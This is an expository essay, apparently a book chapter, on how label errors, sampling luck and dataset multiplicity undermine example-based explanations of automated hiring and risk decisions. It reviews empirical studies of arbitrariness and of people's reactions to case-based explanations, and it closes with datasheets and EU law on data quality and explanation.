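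Personnel files have borderline cases too. Suppose 50 of 100 employees clearly did well, 30 clearly did badly and 20 were in between. The files show a success rate of 50% if the firm tells managers to record doubtful cases as failures, and 70% if it tells them to record those cases as successes. The firm rejects Nora under the first instruction and hires her under the second, whether the threshold is one half or two thirds. The labelling instruction therefore determines the decision, though the managers who set the threshold may believe that they are making the value judgment.

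The firm should reduce this problem by recording doubtful cases as doubtful. But it would still have to decide what counts as doing well, just as the makers of the health program had to decide what counted as need before any hospital set a cut-off. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the related difficulty that the available label often leaves out things decision makers care about. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works for the threshold but not for the labels. Whoever defines the labels should at least tell the managers how the doubtful cases were labelled.

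### A wrong label inside an explanation

Suppose the company shows Nora the file of a former employee with the same CV as hers who is recorded as a failure. That record may be wrong. With the one-sided errors, the files record 58% of people like her as failures, and nearly a third of those people actually succeeded. With uniform errors, about a quarter of the people like her who are recorded as failures would actually have succeeded.

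The existence claim is true only if the company words it carefully, because the file records a failure that never happened. The error does not affect the attribution claim, but it is more serious if the file did influence the decision.

How much a wrong label affects the claim that people like Nora tend to fail depends on the other files. One wrong label among 100 changes the recorded success rate by one percentage point, which hardly matters if the other errors are rare or evenly spread. If they are common and all record successes as failures, the claim is false, even if the file the company shows Nora is labelled correctly.

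The justification claim fails as far as it rests on this employee, since a company can't defend a rejection by citing someone who did the job well. The rejection could still have been right, because a firm with a threshold of two thirds would have rejected Nora on accurate files too. Correcting this one file wouldn't get her hired under a threshold of one half either, because it would raise the recorded success rate only from 42% to 43%, and the other 17 wrong labels would still count against her.

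## How a decision depends on which sample was drawn

Even with accurate labels and perfect sampling, a decision can depend on which people happen to be drawn. Suppose the firm draws five past employees at random from everyone with Nora's features, 60% of whom succeed, and hires her if most of the five succeeded. It hires her in 68% of such samples. With 51 employees, her chance of being hired rises to about 93%.

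She could not tell from the explanation that the sample was unlucky for her. If the firm rejects her, it can show her at least three real people with her features whose files correctly record that they failed. The attribution claim is also true, because those files decided the vote. Only the evidential claim is false, since most people like her succeed. The files did not support that claim strongly, because two successes out of five give a 95% interval of about 5% to 85% for the success rate. If another sample had got her the job, the firm could have shown her equally real and accurate examples of success.

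### How often two models agree

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this kind of luck by *self-consistency*, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same size give the same person the same decision. To estimate it, they train B models and count how many give each answer. If B₀ models predict 0 and B₁ predict 1, the estimate is

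1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree. If 69 of 101 models hired Nora and 32 rejected her, her estimated self-consistency, which is the share of pairs that agree, would be 0.56. As the number of models grows, the estimate approaches the chance that two models both hire her or both reject her, which is 0.683² + 0.317², or about 0.57. The lowest possible limit is 0.5, for someone on whom the models split evenly, so with five cases Nora's self-consistency is not far above the minimum. With 51 cases, it is about 0.87.

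A firm usually has only one training set and can't draw new ones from the population. Cooper and colleagues imitate new samples with the *bootstrap*, which draws cases at random from the existing training set, allowing repeats. They trained 100 logistic regressions on bootstrap samples of COMPAS, a standard dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one particular person would reoffend, but only half predicted that another would.

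They then trained 101 random forests on COMPAS for each of ten splits of the data into training and test sets. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that fewer than about 82% of the models agreed on an answer. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. Self-consistency differed little between racial groups, with an earth mover's distance of 0.007 between their distributions. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether Americans earn more than $50,000, most people were above 0.9. But the models were less consistent about men than about women, with a distance of 0.127 between the two distributions.

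Models trained on different samples can also agree on a wrong decision. If managers recorded 30% of successes as failures, a firm with thousands of files on people like Nora would reject her with practically every sample it drew, so her self-consistency would be close to 1.

### Unfair models or unlucky samples

Researchers often judge a model's fairness by comparing its error rates across groups. Cooper and colleagues found that this comparison also depends heavily on the sample. Individual models trained on the same benchmark had very different error rates for each group, but most of the differences between groups nearly vanished when the researchers looked at many models together. On COMPAS, their ensembles' false positive rates for white and non-white people differed by only 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points, much less than many earlier studies reported.

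Small datasets do not fully explain this result, because Cooper and colleagues also found near-equality in mortgage data with 244,107 records from New York and 576,978 from Texas. The Adult dataset was one of only two exceptions. Cooper and colleagues conclude that experiments with a handful of models can't reliably show that a model is unfair, or that a technique has made it fairer. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a separate study by Ganesh and colleagues that also found large differences in fairness scores between training runs.

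This is a serious criticism of how researchers run experiments, but weaker evidence that real systems are fair. Error rates compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can't reveal bias in the records. The ensembles' figures also leave out everyone for whom the ensemble gave no answer. And an institution that uses a single model may have picked one with a large gap, even if the average gap across the models it could have trained is small.

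### One stranger's record

A different training set need not differ by much. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, ask how much a person's prediction can change when the training set loses one other person. For a person x and a training set S, they define

LUF(x) = max over i and k of |P(h(x) = k) − P(h₋ᵢ(x) = k)|,

where h is the model trained on all of S, h₋ᵢ is the model trained without person i, and k is a possible prediction. If training involves no randomness, the measure is 1 when removing some single person changes x's prediction, and 0 otherwise.

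The firm hires Nora if more than half of its files on people like her show success. If three of five files show success, it hires her, but removing any one of those three would leave two successes in four files, and the firm would reject her. If 60 of 100 files showed success, removing any one file would not change the decision.

A neural network's predictions can depend on one training record even when it is trained on thousands. Black and Fredrikson trained a network on the Adult data that predicted, with 87% confidence, that a self-employed, college-educated woman of 51 earned more than $50,000. When they removed the record of a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry, the retrained network predicted the opposite. In all, 603 predictions changed, or about 2% of the dataset. They had fixed the other sources of randomness in training, so removing the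 record caused these changes.

They repeated the test 100 times, removing a different person each time. About 10% of the people in the Adult data and 7% of those in a German credit dataset received a different prediction at least once. For a network that judged whether two photographs showed the same face, the figure was about 77% after only 50 removals. Neither greater accuracy nor a larger dataset reliably prevented the problem. On most of the datasets, the networks had made many of the affected predictions with more than 90% confidence. Linear models were much more stable, except on the face data, and the few predictions that changed were mostly made with low confidence.

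These percentages include anyone affected by at least one removal, so the chance that one particular stranger's record matters to one particular applicant is much smaller. The results still present a difficulty for example-based explanations, because even if an attribution method found the man whose record changed the woman's prediction, his file would give her no reason she could understand or dispute.

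### Datasets that might have been

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, consider every version of a dataset that someone finds plausible, for example every version in which up to 1% of the labels are different. The prediction for a person is *robust* if every version leads to the same answer. In a linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so Meyer and colleagues could calculate exactly which label changes would move a given prediction most.

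If up to 1% of labels might be wrong, the prediction could change for 38.7% of people in a dataset of mortgage decisions and 49.3% in a dataset of incomes. Even at 0.1%, it could change for 6.1% and 8.9%. These are worst cases, because they assume that the errors fall where they would most affect each person's prediction. Unlike self-consistency, which measures how often a decision changes, robustness measures only whether it could. If ten of the 100 labels on people like Nora might be wrong, her prediction is not robust, because all ten could be successes recorded as failures. But if the ten errors fell at random, the files would still show about 58 successes and the firm would hire her.

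Deciding which datasets are plausible is partly a moral judgment. Someone who thinks an employer underpaid women would consider datasets with higher salaries for women, while someone who thinks it overpaid men would consider datasets with lower salaries for men. Meyer and colleagues found that such choices affect whose predictions are robust. When they allowed errors only in the labels of Black people with low recorded incomes, predictions for white people became much more robust, but predictions for Black people became only modestly more robust. When they allowed errors anywhere, men's predictions were consistently more robust than women's in four of the five states they examined, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

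*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies a narrower kind of alternative, in which the dataset contains the same people but their outcomes are drawn again. This applies to Nora because job performance depends partly on luck. If each of the five employees had a 60% chance of success, redrawing their outcomes would lead to Nora being hired 68% of the time and rejected 32% of the time. So even complete and accurate records of every past employee show only one of the ways their careers could have gone.

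### Arbitrary scores in use

Outside benchmarks, this matters more in some settings than in others. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small changes in how medical AI models were trained changed the predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

Prison data from Catalonia gave a more reassuring result. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time on average, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Similar accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. By their formula, if 78 models were each wrong 35% of the time, pairs of them could agree as little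 as 54% of the time on average. The models in the study gave quite different weights to the same features but mostly made mistakes about the same people.

The results differ from those for COMPAS partly because Singh and Castillo trained all their models on the same data and varied the starting point of the search for a good model, whereas Cooper and colleagues varied the data. The Catalan models also had to satisfy extra conditions, such as never raising a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which left less room for their predictions to differ.

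A person who sees the score can also disregard it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applicants to a selective American university. The researchers trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see for each applicant. On a scale of 1 to 10, the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

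The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would still have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The university also used the score only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, never as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues warn that institutions that tie decisions closely to scores may see very different results. Nora's firm decides by the count of files, so the sample would determine the decision directly.

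### Explanations that change with the data

The example can change even when the decision doesn't. Suppose the firm shows Nora the most similar past employee, and a given employee appears in any one sample with probability s. Two samples then produce the same example with probability

s / (2 − s).

A bootstrap sample contains any particular case with a probability of about 63%, so two such samples would produce the same example only about 46% of the time. Even if every model rejected Nora, she would see two different people in more than half of all pairs of samples. This does not undermine a claim that such a person exists, but it is a good reason to doubt that the person shown explains the rejection.

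Advice on how to get a better decision also depends on the training data. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) studied the cost of recourse, meaning how much a person would have to change to get a favourable decision. They used small neural networks and two datasets, one of 442 diabetes patients and one of 1,000 credit applicants. One of their three methods for generating counterfactuals was the nearest-case search that could produce Aron Nora's example.

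In one study, researchers removed between 1% and 30% of the training cases, starting with those that most increased the average effort recourse required, and retrained the neural networks. Recourse then took significantly less effort in almost every combination of dataset and method. Removing cases at random, or removing those most important for accuracy, often made it take more, so the cases that make recourse harder are not simply the ones the model needs to be accurate.

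The difference between men and women also varied across divisions of the data. With the nearest-case method on the credit data, the gap in the highest cost of recourse averaged 5.8 units across five divisions but reached 13.1 in one. An auditor who looked at only one division could have badly misjudged how the bank's explanations differ between women and men.

### Does the dependence wrong the applicant?

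Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision should rest on consistent and intelligible criteria, not on whether a stranger happened to apply to the same bank. They connect this to European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, similarly links unpredictability in machine learning to legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people affected by such decisions routinely see this kind of arbitrariness as unfair.

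Dependence on the sample can't be wrong in itself. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a model whose predictions never changed with its training data would not be learning from that data. Human judgment is also noisy, so chance would still affect Nora's outcome if a person decided instead. Black and Fredrikson themselves accept arbitrary predictions where little is at stake or where nobody needs a consistent justification.

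Meyer and colleagues also report the view of the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary model is not necessarily a cause for concern, but becomes one when many institutions rely on the same arbitrary results. Nora's case supports the distinction. If ten firms each draw their own five cases, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 100,000. If all ten buy the same model, the chance is 32%, because a single draw then decides her result at every firm.

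Nora seems to have better grounds to complain about unequal risk than about the element of chance. Her risk of wrongful rejection depends on how common her features are. She faces a 32% risk, while an equally able applicant from a group with 51 files faces 7%. The firm could defend the element of chance by comparing its procedure to a lottery, since everyone with Nora's features had the same 68% chance of being hired before it drew the sample, and people often accept lotteries between equally good candidates for scarce places. But the firm draws its sample once and applies it to everybody, so it hires or rejects all the people with her features together.

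The comparison with a lottery no longer holds once the firm explains its decision, because a lottery organiser doesn't tell the losers that people like them tend to fail. If the firm rejects Nora because of an unlucky sample and then cites three accurately recorded failures to justify it, the justification presents chance as a finding about people like her. She can object to that even if using a small sample was reasonable.

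### Averaging, abstaining and leniency

*Bagging* trains many models on bootstrap samples and takes a majority vote. It often improves learning methods that react strongly to small changes in the data, but it doesn't help Nora when the firm has only five files, because resampling them adds no information. Most resamples will have the same majority outcome as the original files, even when that majority is only three to two. The vote therefore repeats the original decision, and the firm still rejects her in 32% of cases.

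Cooper and colleagues let their ensemble abstain when a person's estimated self-consistency falls below a chosen level. They set the level at 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. On the Adult data, individual random forests were wrong 17% of the time, while the ensemble was wrong for about 8% of the people who received an answer. Among the people it set aside, close to 40% of predictions would have been wrong.

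Abstaining leaves many cases undecided. On COMPAS, almost half the people would fall below 0.75, and on Adult the ensemble abstained more often for men than for women. A second version first builds each member of the ensemble by bagging, which makes the members agree more often. It abstained less, and more equally between the sexes, but its error rate on Adult was 14%. Cooper and colleagues argue that unequal abstention may be better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions. Whether it is better depends on what happens to the people left undecided, who may face a long delay or a careless reviewer.

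Abstaining would help Nora only partly. With five files and a level of 0.75, the firm would abstain if two or three showed success, which happens in 58% of samples. It would hire her in 34% and reject her in the remaining 9%, where at most one file shows success. In those rejections the resampled models nearly all agree, so the firm would appear confident. Among the samples that lead to a decision, the share of wrongful rejections falls from 32% to about 21%. Abstaining would answer her complaint about a false justification in the close cases, because the firm would admit that its files are not enough to decide.

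Differential privacy limits the effect of a single stranger more directly. Black and Fredrikson prove that with privacy parameters ε and δ, their measure can't exceed

e^ε − 1 + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, removing one person from the training data can change the probability of any prediction by at most about 11 percentage points. Above about ε = 0.7, this bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so no longer limits the change. Differential privacy also adds randomness to training, so a decision that no longer depends on one other person's data may depend on that randomness instead.

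Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreement between the models by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of them assigns. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant, and add that each score still comes from one model that people can inspect. The policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for single scoring models trained on the same data, but it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17%. It also had the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for the two outcomes) of the policies they tested, which included a majority vote and choosing a model at random.

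Part of that success comes from the makeup of the training data. Confirming that someone has not reoffended takes five years, so for the most recent years the training set included only people who had reoffended. About 55% of the training set had reoffended, compared with 29% of the test set. Models trained on such records will tend to overestimate risk, and leniency partly corrects for that. Singh and Castillo note that anyone who trains a model at the time of use faces the same shortage of confirmed good outcomes.

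Leniency suits punishment better than hiring, where places are limited. Suppose the firm had ten models, each based on its own random sample of five cases, and hired anyone whom at least one model selected. Nora would almost certainly get the job, but so would 83% of applicants with a 30% chance of doing it well.

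## What people conclude from examples, and what information about the data adds

An example misleads Nora only if she draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have tested what people conclude from similar cases, usually by asking volunteers to judge decisions about somebody else. The results seem to conflict. People considered such explanations unfair in some experiments, trusted them too much in others, and used them to catch a model's mistakes in at least one.

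### Judging whether a decision was fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote stories about people who had received an unfavourable decision from a computer, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a higher car insurance premium. Some stories gave no explanation of the decision, and the others gave one of four kinds. *Input influence* explanations listed how much each feature counted for or against the person. *Sensitivity* explanations listed the changes that would have led to a different result. *Demographic* explanations gave outcome rates for people of the same age, sex or occupation. *Case-based* explanations described the most similar person in the training data.

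In the car insurance story that Leake discusses, Sarah does not get the cheapest premium. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a similar driver who had one accident in the following year. The explanation also mentions "thousands of similar cases" but gives no figures for them.

Nineteen people discussed such stories in a laboratory, and several of their objections were good. One complained of not knowing how many previous customers the company was relying on. Another, reading about a promotion, said that Joel's poor performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly, because other things could have influenced Joel. Both participants, who had no training in statistics, were questioning the evidential claim.

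The ratings are harder to interpret. When 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, the kind they saw mostly made no significant difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In a further experiment, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. They rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate when the explanation was case-based than when it was sensitivity-based. Case-based explanations occasionally got lower ratings than the other kinds too.

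Leake points out that an effect seen mainly when people compare explanations side by side may not carry over to a system that gives only one kind, which is Nora's usual situation. This is only partly reassuring for her firm, since one reason for the difference may be that people don't notice what an explanation leaves out until they see another that includes it.

The people and explanations in these stories were fictional. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four kinds of explanation on a real model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. They asked 160 online workers to judge six defendants each. The case-based explanations were typically counts of identical training cases, like the one for Iliana, where six of the ten matches had reoffended.

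Participants rated case-based explanations as less fair than the input influence and demographic ones, but the differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). They appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race. Dodge later cited both experiments as evidence that users dislike case-based explanations, but neither supports a conclusion that strong.

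The participants' reasons are more informative than their ratings. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. This objection is statistically sound. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, the 95% interval for the reoffending rate runs from about 32% to 76%, so the files are weak evidence that most such people reoffend. Support was similarly weak for 24% of the test cases, in which between 45% and 55% of the identical people had the predicted outcome.

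Participants rated predictions as less fair when the defendant would have received the opposite prediction if their recorded race had been different. This gap tended to be larger with case-based and sensitivity explanations than with the two kinds that describe the model as a whole. All these defendants were close to the model's decision boundary, where similar people tend to have mixed outcomes, so readers could infer from the count of identical cases that the prediction was uncertain. They could not tell from the count that race had changed the prediction, but this was explicit in the sensitivity explanation.

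An explanation should lead people to doubt a decision when the evidence for it is weak, so a low fairness rating does not always mean that the explanation is poor.

### When examples persuade too well

Dodge also cites an experiment in which explanations led people to follow bad advice. Forty-five people without diabetes chose a higher or lower insulin dose for a patient, with help from a program that was right two thirds of the time. One group saw only the program's advice, another saw the advice and a rule behind it, and a third saw the advice and an example. After 18 practice rounds, in which they learned that the program could be wrong, they made 30 more decisions. The people who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw neither, but did not make significantly more correct decisions.

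The researchers counted how often people followed advice without separating good advice from bad, so the effect on bad advice has to be inferred. If an explanation makes people follow advice 10 percentage points more often but raises their accuracy by only 2 points, and the program is right two thirds of the time, they must be following its wrong advice 12 points more often. The experiment provides no evidence that examples help people tell good advice from bad, though with only about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

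*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports a related effect from two experiments, with 349 people in total, using a program that classifies images of handwritten digits. Participants who saw similar training cases thought the program's mistakes were more correct than participants who saw no examples did.

This may be because the examples came from a twin system, which looks for training cases that the model treats as similar. If a network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the closest cases will often be 9s that look rather like that 4. They help show why the network made the mistake, but they also make the mistake look reasonable. In the hiring case, a faithful example of this kind could convince Nora that a wrong rejection was right.

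Examples can also improve people's opinion of a program that has just failed. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program guesses what people are drawing. When the program failed, some users saw *normative* examples, typical drawings of the thing they were trying to draw. These users felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. *Comparative* examples, similar drawings of other things, did not always improve opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limitations.

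In a companion to the insulin experiment, with 45 other people, examples did not significantly help participants predict the program's advice or identify the factor behind it. How well people thought they understood the program was also unrelated to how well they did on either task.

### When examples expose mistakes

Chen and colleagues (2023) obtained a much better result in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what someone's profession was, based on a short biography. Each participant first judged 16 people without the model, then judged the same 16 again with its predictions, half of them with feature weights and half with the two most similar training cases. Each similar case came with the model's prediction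 and the correct answer.

| Help available | Correct on income (%) | Correct on profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Prediction and feature weights | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Prediction and two similar cases | 71.1 | 71.2 |

Participants with examples did better than both people working alone and the model, which was correct for 62.5% of the people in the test. Copying the correct answer from a similar case would not have produced this result, since that method is right only about 60% of the time.

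Much of the benefit came from seeing the model fail on similar people. Across both tasks, participants saw 78 wrong predictions with examples. They gave the correct answer 20 times out of 23 when the model had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 when it had been right about both. In this test, whenever the model had been wrong about both similar cases, its prediction for the new person was also wrong.

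However, participants' advantage over the model depends on how Chen and colleagues chose the test cases. They deliberately included many of the models' mistakes, while in ordinary use the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the profession model 75.4%. If participants had caught the same share of mistakes and accepted the same share of correct predictions at those rates, their accuracy with examples would have been about 81% and 76%, practically the same as the models' own. That would still have been better than with feature weights, at about 73% in both tasks. Chen and colleagues also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much examples helped beyond the prediction alone.

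Participants were poor judges of which type of explanation helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights had done better with examples.

These results are easier to reconcile with the others if we consider whether the examples could reveal a mistake. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature-based explanations. That study used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so they could not show readers where the model went wrong. The designers of the insulin experiment likewise saw their examples as illustrations of the program's past successes. Readers can check a prediction against examples that are free to disagree with it, but examples chosen to agree can be expected to make the prediction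 more convincing whether or not it is right.

Nora's firm could apply this by showing her the model's prediction for each former employee next to the recorded outcome. Each prediction would have to come from a model trained without that employee's file, because a model that has memorised its training cases will appear to be right about all of them. The method also works only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. If managers recorded successes as failures, the predictions of a model trained on their records will tend to match those records, so the model will look reliable to Nora.

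Nora also knows little about the firm's former employees, whereas the participants could use their own knowledge of salaries and professions. Chen and colleagues expect warnings about a model's mistakes to be especially useful to people who know little about the subject, because they have few other reasons to disagree with the model. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

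### Whether people notice skewed data

An applicant who sees one or two files from the training set can't tell who is missing from the rest. One remedy is to describe the whole set. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) presents a display that does this, with questions and answers about how the developers collected the data, who is in them, what they are suitable for and what problems they have. In preliminary interviews, more than half of the 17 participants did not know that machine learning could be unfair. One reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate.

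Anik and Bunt then showed the display to 27 people for four imaginary systems. For two of them, which recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, the display showed small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems. For the other two, which assessed university applications and recognised speakers, the data were fairly balanced. Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more (a median score of 31 against 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42) and thought they were fairer (22.5 against 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28). Scores did not differ significantly between experts and beginners.

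This suggests that ordinary people can recognise poor data when someone describes them clearly. But the same two systems always had the poor data, and people may be more suspicious of a computer that recommends bail than of one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. Anik and Bunt also did not include a group that saw no description. The interviews are better evidence that the content mattered, because 22 of the 27 participants said that their trust depended on what the display contained. The other five said that simply having the display made them trust the systems more, which a firm with bad data could exploit.

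Two thirds of the participants found the demographic information most influential. One expert explained that if an applicant from India saw that Indians made up only 1% of the data, they might suspect that the model had not learned about people like them. This is a reasonable use of the figures, but demographics can also give false reassurance. For example, a demographic chart could look perfect even for the files in which selection by outcome turned a 60% success rate into one third.

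People seem to find it much harder to notice a skew when they see only examples. Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed people training images for a program that recognises facial expressions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy ones mostly Black. Most participants did not notice the pattern, but they were more likely to perceive bias once they saw the program perform worse for one racial group. A rejected applicant can rarely make that comparison, because she sees only her own result. A bar chart shows proportions that someone looking at pictures has to work out, which may be why Anik and Bunt's participants did better.

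Choosing influential examples does not solve the problem either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) added misleading signals to training images so that models learned to rely on them. They tested several kinds of explanation, including rankings of the training images by their influence on a prediction. These were ineffective at revealing the signal to people who did not already know what to look for, especially when it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Suppose most of the firm's unsuccessful employees had submitted scanned CVs and most of the successful ones digital files. The CVs that most influenced Nora's rejection might all be scans, but she would probably look for the reason in their content.

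### What could accompany an example

Participants' objections suggest what a better explanation would include. They wanted to know how many people the comparison was based on, how the developers had collected the data and how many errors the data contained. The table adds some information that people are less likely to ask for.

| Information | What Nora could judge from it | What the firm needs in order to provide it |
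|---|---|---|
| Distance to the case shown | Whether "most similar" means a gap of two months or six years | Its files |
| Number of comparable cases, with their outcomes | Whether the case shown is typical | Its files |
| How the firm chose the case | Whether it could have shown her a different one | A rule fixed in advance |
| How people came to be in the files | Whether the recorded rate applies to applicants | Evidence about people who are not in the files |
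| Label errors, separately for successes and failures | In which direction the recorded rate is wrong | An audit against better evidence |
| Self-consistency | Whether another sample might have changed the decision | Models trained on resampled files |

Suppose the firm rejects Nora because only 42 of its 100 matching files show success. It shows her one of the failures, explains that it picked the file at random from those that match hers exactly, and tells her how many of the 100 succeeded. She now knows that the example is typical and closely comparable to her own case. The firm adds that her self-consistency is about 0.92, because nearly all resamples of these files lead to the same rejection. All the information she has so far supports the decision.

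The firm then mentions that it has audited 50 of the files. In 30 of them the employee had really succeeded, but managers had recorded nine of those 30 as failures. They had correctly recorded the other 20 as failures. Correcting for these errors raises the success rate from 42% to 60%, which is above the firm's threshold of 50%, so the firm should have hired her. The audit is small, so the true rate of such errors is uncertain. If it is between 15% and 49%, the corrected success rate is between about 49% and 83%, and nearly all of that range is above the threshold. The audit result gives Nora a better reason to contest the decision than any number of further examples would.

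A firm that publishes only easily calculated information could therefore make a bad decision look better. Distances, counts and self-consistency come directly from the records and reflect their faults. Information about label errors and people missing from the records requires outside evidence, which costs money and may embarrass the firm. If the firm has no such evidence, it should at least say that it hasn't checked, because readers may take silence to mean the records are sound.

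Designers have built parts of such a display. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, describe an interface for heart recordings that shows a new recording's nearest neighbours individually and in summary. The user can also edit the recording and watch the output change. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), health professionals and patients used summaries of patient data more than any other part of a dashboard. Most of the patients (68.6%) used the dashboard's counterfactual recommendations to suggest ways of reducing risk, but they relied on the data summaries for more detail about how the recommendations would help. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, propose combining descriptions of the data with explanations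 of the decision process, after some of their participants asked for both to judge fairness.

Documentation for developers already includes some of the same information. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet* that records why and how its makers created it, what it contains, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Anik and Bunt based their display on datasheets but adapted them for ordinary users. For example, they dropped the questions about creators, funding and maintenance because interview participants had not found the answers useful.

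A datasheet would be a good place to record how people came to be in the firm's files and how often the labels are wrong. But it describes the dataset as a whole, while the distance to the nearest case, the number of comparable files and the self-consistency of a decision differ from person to person. The firm would have to calculate these for Nora. A datasheet could accurately describe a collection of 10,000 files as large and varied even if only two were about people like her.

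*Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance that the UK Information Commissioner's Office published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, comes closer to what the applicant needs. One of the six types of explanation it recommends is a *data explanation*, which covers the data used in a particular decision and the data used to train and test the model. Another, the *fairness explanation*, covers the steps an organisation took to avoid bias. Unlike datasheets, the guidance addresses the people affected by decisions, but it is non-binding advice on good practice. A firm could follow it by describing its data sources in general terms, without stating how few cases resemble hers.

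### What the law requires

European law regulates both the quality of training data and the explanation of decisions, but largely treats them separately. None of the main provisions expressly requires a firm to tell a rejected applicant about the limits of its data.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data-quality requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include most systems for selecting job applicants and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Their training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Article 10 governs how providers build their systems. Other articles require providers to document their data for regulators and to give relevant information to the organisations that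 use the system, such as Nora's firm. Nora herself does not receive this information under these provisions.

The Act does not specify a kind of representativeness. This matters because files that match the applicants' demographics can still greatly understate how many applicants would succeed. A regulator could use the words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" to object to this, but only if it looks beyond demographics.

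Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role the AI system played and of "the main elements of the decision". The right applies to a decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nora could use it to learn that a model had scored her and that her short tenure counted against her. She could argue that the quality of the evidence is a main element of any decision based on past cases, but the article doesn't mention training data.

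Under the Act's original timetable, both articles would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The date from which a particular firm must comply therefore depends on the Act's amended timetable.

The right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions comes from a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data.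 The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula alone would not be enough.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A firm could do this with a counterfactual explanation, telling Nora that she would have got the job with two more years of tenure, without mentioning that managers had misrecorded nearly a third of the successes among people like her.

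The judgment's reasoning could still support an argument for disclosure. The court reasoned that people need the information to express their point of view and contest the decision. Nora can't effectively contest a claim about people like her if she doesn't know how many of them were in the data or how reliable their records are. The court did not decide in 2025 whether an explanation without this information is meaningful, but a future court could conclude that it is not, at least where the firm relies on past cases to defend its decision.

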